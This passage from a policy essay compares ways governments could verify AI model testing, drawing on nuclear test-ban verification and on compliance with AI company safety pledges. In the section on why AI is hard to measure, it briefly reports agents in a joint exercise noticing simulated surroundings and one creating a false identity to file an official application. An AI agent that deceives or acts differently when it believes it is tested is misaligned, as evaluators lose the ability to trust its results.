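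A resisting government is unlikely to give a foreign institute full editorial control over a report on an unreleased model. The letter also calls for disclosure of the evaluators' methods and access, which may be easier to obtain. If the host insists on keeping the findings confidential, the evaluators can at least publish how long they had, which version they tested and which requests the company refused. Other governments could then judge how far to trust a reassuring result.

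### Relying on another country's testers

A government that will not admit foreign auditors may accept auditors from its own country. It would accredit private firms against an agreed standard, and these firms would examine the developers and send foreign partners a certificate or a summary. The partners would learn that someone outside the developer had checked its work, but they would still have to trust the government that accredited the auditor, and the auditor might depend on the developer for future work.

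This design is only partly developed. The White House accord promises outside auditors but doesn't name a standard, and NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes evaluators who face conflicts of interest and have much less power than the companies they assess. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance, from a short audit to continuous checks that should work even if the developer is deceptive. An agreement could use such levels to specify which kind of audit a certificate represents.

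Private firms do have useful skills. Scale AI, an American data company, worked with CAISI to build a test of 600 chemistry questions that could serve harmless or dangerous purposes, and has run it on about 30 frontier models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The company keeps the questions secret, so a foreign government would have to take their quality on trust or ask to see a sample.

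Under mutual recognition, each government goes further and treats another's test as if it were its own. This requires no further disclosure, but it provides no more assurance than the original test did. Governments have no such arrangement for AI yet, but the Common Criteria scheme in computer security is a precedent. About 30 countries, including the United States, France and Japan, accept each other's certificates for products such as firewalls and smart cards, though generally only at the lower levels of assurance. A government can still insist on its own evaluation for more sensitive uses.

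AI institutes could likewise start with routine benchmark scores. The disagreements in the third exercise are a good reason to postpone judging whether an agent behaved safely.

### Revealing only the result

A more ambitious design, inspired by the missile sensor, would have a technical system check the model and report only the result. One version uses a secure enclave, a sealed area of a computer chip. The developer loads its secret weights and the evaluator loads its secret questions. The chip runs the test, deletes the data and releases a score. In another version, the developer runs the test itself and produces a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others verify that a calculation was correct without seeing the data behind it.

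Either system could show that the model with a given fingerprint achieved a given score, but not that the questions were good or that the developer had no other model. Chips with secure enclaves are already on sale, though a suspicious government would worry about hidden flaws in a chip that a rival had designed. Zero-knowledge proofs need so much extra computing that they are still impractical for long tests of the largest models. Neither method has a public record of use between governments that distrust each other.

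A trusted organisation can do a similar job without new mathematics. In July 2026 NIST opened a closed testing environment in which developers submit models and NIST runs them on questions they have not seen. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, the programme begins with quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it is meant to measure performance, not danger. For a disputed test, the parties would need a host that both trust. Coe and Vaynman warn that one side may doubt a third party's impartiality or fear that the other side will infiltrate it, as American intelligence reportedly did with the UN inspectors in Iraq.

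A bare score also makes mistakes in the test harder to find. In the third exercise, testers found the wrongly named file by reading transcripts. If they had received only a score, they would have blamed the model. Developers and evaluators should therefore first run the whole test on an open model, where everyone can read the transcripts, and seal the system only after fixing the faults.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

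The United States and the Soviet Union once settled a dispute about testing methods by trying the methods on each other's bombs. In July 1974 they signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear weapon tests to 150 kilotons, the energy of 150,000 tonnes of TNT. Neither country ratified it for 16 years. Both said they would respect the limit, but the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably broken it.

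Much of the dispute was about the rock beneath the test sites. Scientists estimated the size of a distant explosion from its seismic waves, and the ground at the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan carried those waves better than the ground in Nevada. A formula based on American tests could therefore make a legal Soviet explosion appear to exceed the limit.

The Soviet government wanted to rely on seismometers, which can stand far from the explosion. The Americans preferred CORRTEX, a method that uses a cable buried close to the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and engineers calculate the explosion's power from how fast the cable shortens. But this method puts foreign engineers at the test site, and the cable can pick up electrical signals that reveal something about the weapon's design. Engineers could reduce that risk with a device that blocked the signals.

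In 1988 the two governments agreed to compare the methods. On 17 August, Soviet scientists measured an American explosion on site in Nevada. On 14 September, American scientists did the same at the Soviet site. Seismic stations in both countries also recorded each explosion, so the scientists could check the rival methods against each other.

In June 1990, the two governments signed new verification rules that allowed both methods. For tests with a planned size above 50 kilotons, the other side could ask to use cables at the site or seismic stations in the host country. The hosts could choose which of two identical sets of equipment the visitors used, and could inspect the other set. The treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990.

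Other factors also contributed to this success. Relations had improved greatly under Mikhail Gorbachev, and the two countries had already accepted inspections of missile sites. The agreement also came late, since the Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test that October. But neither side had to accept the other's method on faith, and each gave the other the same access it received.

American and Chinese institutes could try something similar while disclosing very little. Each would test the same two open-weight models, one American and one Chinese, with its own methods, and they would exchange scores and transcripts. They might find that they disagree mainly about prompts or scoring, which would be useful to know before anyone argues about an unreleased model. The two governments would also have some technical work to do together while their incident channel remains unopened.

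If the parties later move to supervised tests, they can copy the rule about equipment. The visitors would bring two sets of questions of the same kind and difficulty. The host would pick one to examine for malicious code or attempts to extract secrets, and the visitors would run the other. Because the host could train a model on the set it examined, the visitors would need new questions next time.

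### Why an AI model is harder to measure

AI testing differs from nuclear testing in the most important respect, because the Americans and Soviets agreed on what to measure, even though they disagreed about how to measure it. An explosion releases a single amount of energy, and the treaty set a single limit on it. The host country could also tell the visitors how large an explosion was, which helped them correct their instruments.

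An AI model has no single "amount of danger" that two methods could both estimate. If a treaty limited "hacking ability", the parties would first have to decide whether the model that solved 67% of one set of puzzles and 10% of another was above or below the limit. Anka Reuel, a researcher at Stanford University, told NPR that testing whole systems or groups of agents introduces more variation than testing a single model.

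Unlike a bomb, an AI agent may also behave differently because it is being tested. In the third joint exercise, some agents appeared to notice that their surroundings were simulated. One created a false identity and used it to submit an official application, while describing the task as an exercise. The testers could not be sure what the same agent would do with real tools.

Finally, a model's test result can become outdated, unlike the measurement of an explosion, because the model can change after the test. Its developer can train it further, and a customer can connect it to better tools. An agreement should therefore specify how long a result remains valid and which changes require a new test.

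Negotiators can still agree on a number if they define it narrowly enough. They would have to specify the model version, the tasks, the tools, the number of attempts, the amount of computing power and the scoring rules. Two institutes could then check each other's scores much as the American and Soviet scientists checked each other's yields. But the score would measure only performance on those tasks, and developers would soon learn to do well on them. The parties could still use it to decide when a closer examination is needed.

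## Judging what an agreement achieved

A long list of signatories may only show that an agreement is weak, because a text that requires little is easy to sign. The New Delhi declaration has 90 endorsers but no clause on testing, while the two parties to the British and American memorandum went on to test models together.

Parties find it easiest to comply with a text that demands little, so high compliance may not show that an agreement achieved much, even though it reflects what the parties did after signing.

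### Keeping easy promises

By the mid-1990s, many scholars had noticed that states usually keep their international agreements, although hardly anyone punishes them for breaking one. The "managerial school" concluded that penalties matter little. It attributed most breaches to vague rules or a shortage of money and skilled staff, and recommended clarifying the rules and helping the party that has fallen behind instead.

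In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996), the political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom agreed that states generally complied with treaties but rejected the conclusion others drew from this. States choose what to promise, and they often write treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. In 1985, for example, a group of European countries and Canada promised to cut sulphur emissions by 30%. They all met the target, but domestic policies had already taken several of them most of the way.

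Suppose two developers each release ten models a year. The first has always let outsiders test eight of them, promises to continue, and does so. The second has let outsiders test two, promises eight, and allows six. The first has kept its promise without changing anything, while the second has broken its promise but lets outsiders test four more models a year than before.

A company that promises what it already does gains nothing by breaking its word. But if a company promises to delay each release by a month for testing, it can gain a month's sales by breaking that promise, and embarrassment may not be enough to stop it. Parties may therefore need the threat of penalties to keep a demanding promise, even if they kept easy ones without it.

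Defenders of weaker agreements can point to *Compliance with International Agreements* (Simmons 1998), a review of research in which agreements influence states through reputation, domestic politics and shared norms as well as punishment. A promise to continue an existing practice can also be useful if a new government or chief executive would otherwise drop it. Some costly rules also work well. In the 1970s, governments required new oil tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, and shipowners almost always complied, although they had widely ignored earlier limits on dumping oil at sea. But ports could easily check for the tanks and turn away ships without them, so this case also supports Downs and colleagues' view that deep commitments need enforcement.

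*Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* (Raustiala, 2000) distinguishes compliance, which means that behaviour matches a rule, from effectiveness, which means that the rule changed behaviour. Judging a testing pledge by its effectiveness requires an estimate of what the parties would have done without it, but most of the evidence on AI pledges is about compliance.

### The White House pledges of 2023

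In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the commitments, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or about 76%. The whole team settled the rest by discussion. They attributed many of the disagreements to vague wording in the commitments, which gives the managerial school some support.

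The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The companies did much worse on testing, averaging 35% on the red-teaming commitment. Seven showed that they did their own red-teaming and eight showed that they used outsiders, but only OpenAI and Anthropic covered all the risks listed in the commitment. They were also the only companies that demonstrably shared non-public information about risks with the government, through their agreements with the US institute.

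The companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated sound and images, partly because those that make neither received full marks. The eight that make them averaged 84%. The commitment to protect model weights had the lowest average, which the study gives as 17% in one place and 23% in another. The difference apparently comes from Palantir's score, which is zero in the text and 100% in the table.

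A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. This is a serious limitation for security measures, which a company may have good reason to keep private. It is less serious for red-teaming, because a company can disclose that it tested a model without revealing how to attack it.

The study cannot show how much the pledges changed companies' behavior. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' existing practices were closer to the commitments. If so, the companies that found the pledge easiest signed first, much as Downs and colleagues would expect. Wang and colleagues recommend that, perhaps six months after making a pledge, companies report what they have done and whether they would have done it anyway.

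The scores are almost two years old. Google DeepMind and Microsoft have since signed testing agreements with CAISI, so at least four companies would probably pass today on the question about sharing information with the government.

### The Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments set a clearer test. Sixteen developers signed them at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. The companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models, including before deployment, and to set thresholds for intolerable risk. If they could not keep a model's risks below those thresholds, they would not develop or deploy it. Each company was to publish a framework explaining how it would do this. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives the deadline as 10 February 2025.

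In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed frameworks from 12 of the 20 companies. Six had published none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts all eight as having broken the promise. Counting IBM and Samsung as compliant would raise the compliance rate from 60% to 70%.

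The timing suggests that the pledge led some companies to publish their frameworks sooner, though some might have published without it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the summit, so they could comply without doing anything new. The other nine published afterwards. According to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), more than half of the frameworks appeared in 2025, the year of the deadline.

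The frameworks are weaker as plans for testing. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that all 12 describe safeguards for deployment and some form of accountability, but only nine cover when or how often the company will run evaluations, and seven include a commitment to bring out a model's full abilities during tests.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. On risk analysis and evaluation, the median was 17%, and a company that adopted every rival's best practice would reach only 39%, the lowest such ceiling among the study's four categories. Low scores are not surprising, because the industry is young and the standard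 was demanding. But the study also found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions of their frameworks without a clear justification.

These scores apply to the companies' written frameworks, not their conduct. Bengio and colleagues report that outsiders have rarely checked whether companies follow their frameworks, partly because there is no standard way to audit compliance.

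Since the Seoul summit, governments have given the frameworks legal force. Signatories of the EU code must supply one to the AI Office, including Mistral AI, for which METR found no published framework. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Such penalties give companies an incentive to promise less, so that they have less to violate. Regulators therefore need to set minimum requirements for the frameworks' contents, as the EU code does, or companies may improve their compliance by lowering their own standards.

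### Reporting under the Hiroshima process

The G7's Hiroshima process, which Japan began in 2023, produced a code of conduct with 11 actions for AI developers. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, opened a system for reporting on these actions. Organisations answer standard questions about risk assessment, incident reporting and other practices, and the OECD publishes the answers. The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

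Participation then seems to have stalled. The first reports were due in April 2025. On 4 May 2026, *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page by the American policy group CAIDP, still counted 25 organisations with published reports. Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the participants, but also telecommunications companies, consultancies and universities, so the total is a poor measure of how many frontier developers take part.

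The OECD does not score the answers or certify the participants, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*. So there is no pass rate for testing to compare with the White House or Seoul figures. The OECD's review of the first round found that many organisations were developing more sophisticated evaluation methods, but the review relied on the organisations' own descriptions.

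The OECD launched a simpler version of its reporting framework on 28 May 2026, aimed particularly at small and medium-sized firms, and reports received by 1 September will feed into its next review. Participation will probably rise as a result. But reports from 100 small firms on how they use AI will not show whether anyone has tested a frontier model properly. It would be more useful to count the frontier developers that report and compare each one's answers with its answers from the previous year.

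### Six questions to ask of a text

Counts of signatures and reports can leave out the details that matter most for testing. A reader can find many of these details by asking six questions: which frontier developers the text covers, which tests it names, who performs them, who sees the results, by what date, and what follows a failure. The table applies these questions to four outcomes of autumn 2026. "Not public" means the answer does not appear in published accounts.

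| Question | G7 presidency summary | Paris Call | US–China dialogue | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which developers? | Not public | Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and others, but not Google, Meta, xAI or the leading Chinese developers | Not public | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Which tests? | Not public | Three areas of risk, but no particular test | None agreed; Bessent expects an exchange of testing practices | None; a check on whether internal controls work |
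| Who performs them? | Nobody yet; ministers considered a high-level group | Qualified independent evaluators, "where appropriate" | Not public | An external auditor or evaluator for each company |
| Who sees the results? | Not public | The public, if the findings are not sensitive | Not public | A committee of the company's board |
| By what date? | Not public | None | None for testing | None |
| What follows a failure? | Nothing binding on the other members | No sanction beyond national rules | Not public | No legal penalty |

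None of the four is known to name a specific test or a date for the first test. The accord covers more of the leading American developers, and the Paris Call has the better rule on publication. Because Anthropic and OpenAI signed both, the governments in the Paris Call could ask them to publish the non-sensitive parts of their accord audits in the planned public repository.

Stanciuc notes that the Paris Call sets no shared limits on risk, so the signatories have not agreed which test result would count as a failure. Diario Huarpe's *OpenAI y Microsoft respaldan un pacto global* reports that no international authority could order a company to stop a model either. ABC Color reported that policymakers did promise to clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. Clear liability could make companies more careful, but it would mainly help people after the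 harm had occurred.

The questions do not measure how much an agreement requires its parties to change, so it also helps to check which promises require something new. In the Paris Call, developers promise to inform the public about their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. Wang and colleagues found that all 16 companies in their study already reported capabilities, since this helps to sell the product. The promise to support independent evaluation could change developers' behavior more, but it has the most qualifications.

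### Early signs of failure

If an agreement sets no deadline, that is a warning sign on the day it is signed. The Seoul deadline let outsiders identify which companies were late, and a watchdog called The Midas Project published a tracker soon after the deadline passed. Nobody can do this for the Paris Call, because its framework has no due date.

It is also a bad sign if the agreement does not assign the work to a specific body. The OECD runs the Hiroshima reports, but the Paris repository still has no host. Funding is harder to check because governments seldom announce that they have provided none, but an outsider can look for staff, a work plan or a request for bids. France has at least some staff to offer. According to UA.News, its digital minister said France would continue the work in Europe through INESIA, its AI evaluation institute, and Inria, a public research institute. But both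 institutes have other work, and she did not announce a separate budget.

The next warning sign is that nobody calls a second meeting. This should be clear for the G7 by the end of December. The Paris signatories could reasonably take six months to choose a host for the repository and publish a first result. If they have done neither by May 2027, the project is probably in trouble.

An agreement can avoid all these problems and still achieve little. The Hiroshima system has an organisation, dates and regular reviews, yet participation did not grow for about a year. American and Chinese officials met repeatedly between September and November without opening their incident channel. A meeting is a good sign only if the parties have done something since the last one, such as running a test or exchanging a report.

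### Does a weak agreement help or get in the way?

Supporters of weak agreements can point to what came out of the Seoul summit, including the network of AI safety institutes and its joint tests. The companies' safety frameworks were also voluntary at first. By the time the EU code and California's law referred to them, several developers had already written one, so it was harder to argue that requiring them was impractical.

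The opposite worry is that a pledge makes a problem look solved. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can give the illusion of significant action while a company changes nothing. The White House pledges were supposed to last until regulation covered the same issues. More than three years later, no federal law requires developers to submit their models for testing. The pledges may have eased the pressure for such a law, but Congress might have failed to act without them, and the present administration dislikes regulation. The 1963 nuclear test ban is a clearer example because it weakened the campaign for a complete ban.

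Evaluators who stay in contact can agree on how to run a test, but they cannot make a developer accept one that would delay a profitable release. In *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Downs again disputed the managerial view that enforcement hardly matters. If he is right, a series of easy agreements will not lead to a demanding one unless the parties add penalties along the way.

On balance, the evidence from AI so far supports weak agreements that give specialists joint work. These agreements have produced methods that a stronger one would also need, and there is little sign that joint exercises on open-weight models have made legislators complacent. Company pledges are riskier. Of the four outcomes, the White House accord seems the most likely to reduce pressure for legislation, because legislators could justify waiting by citing audits they cannot read. A committee considering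 a testing law could ask the six companies for their auditors' names and main findings by a fixed date, and proceed with the law if they refuse.
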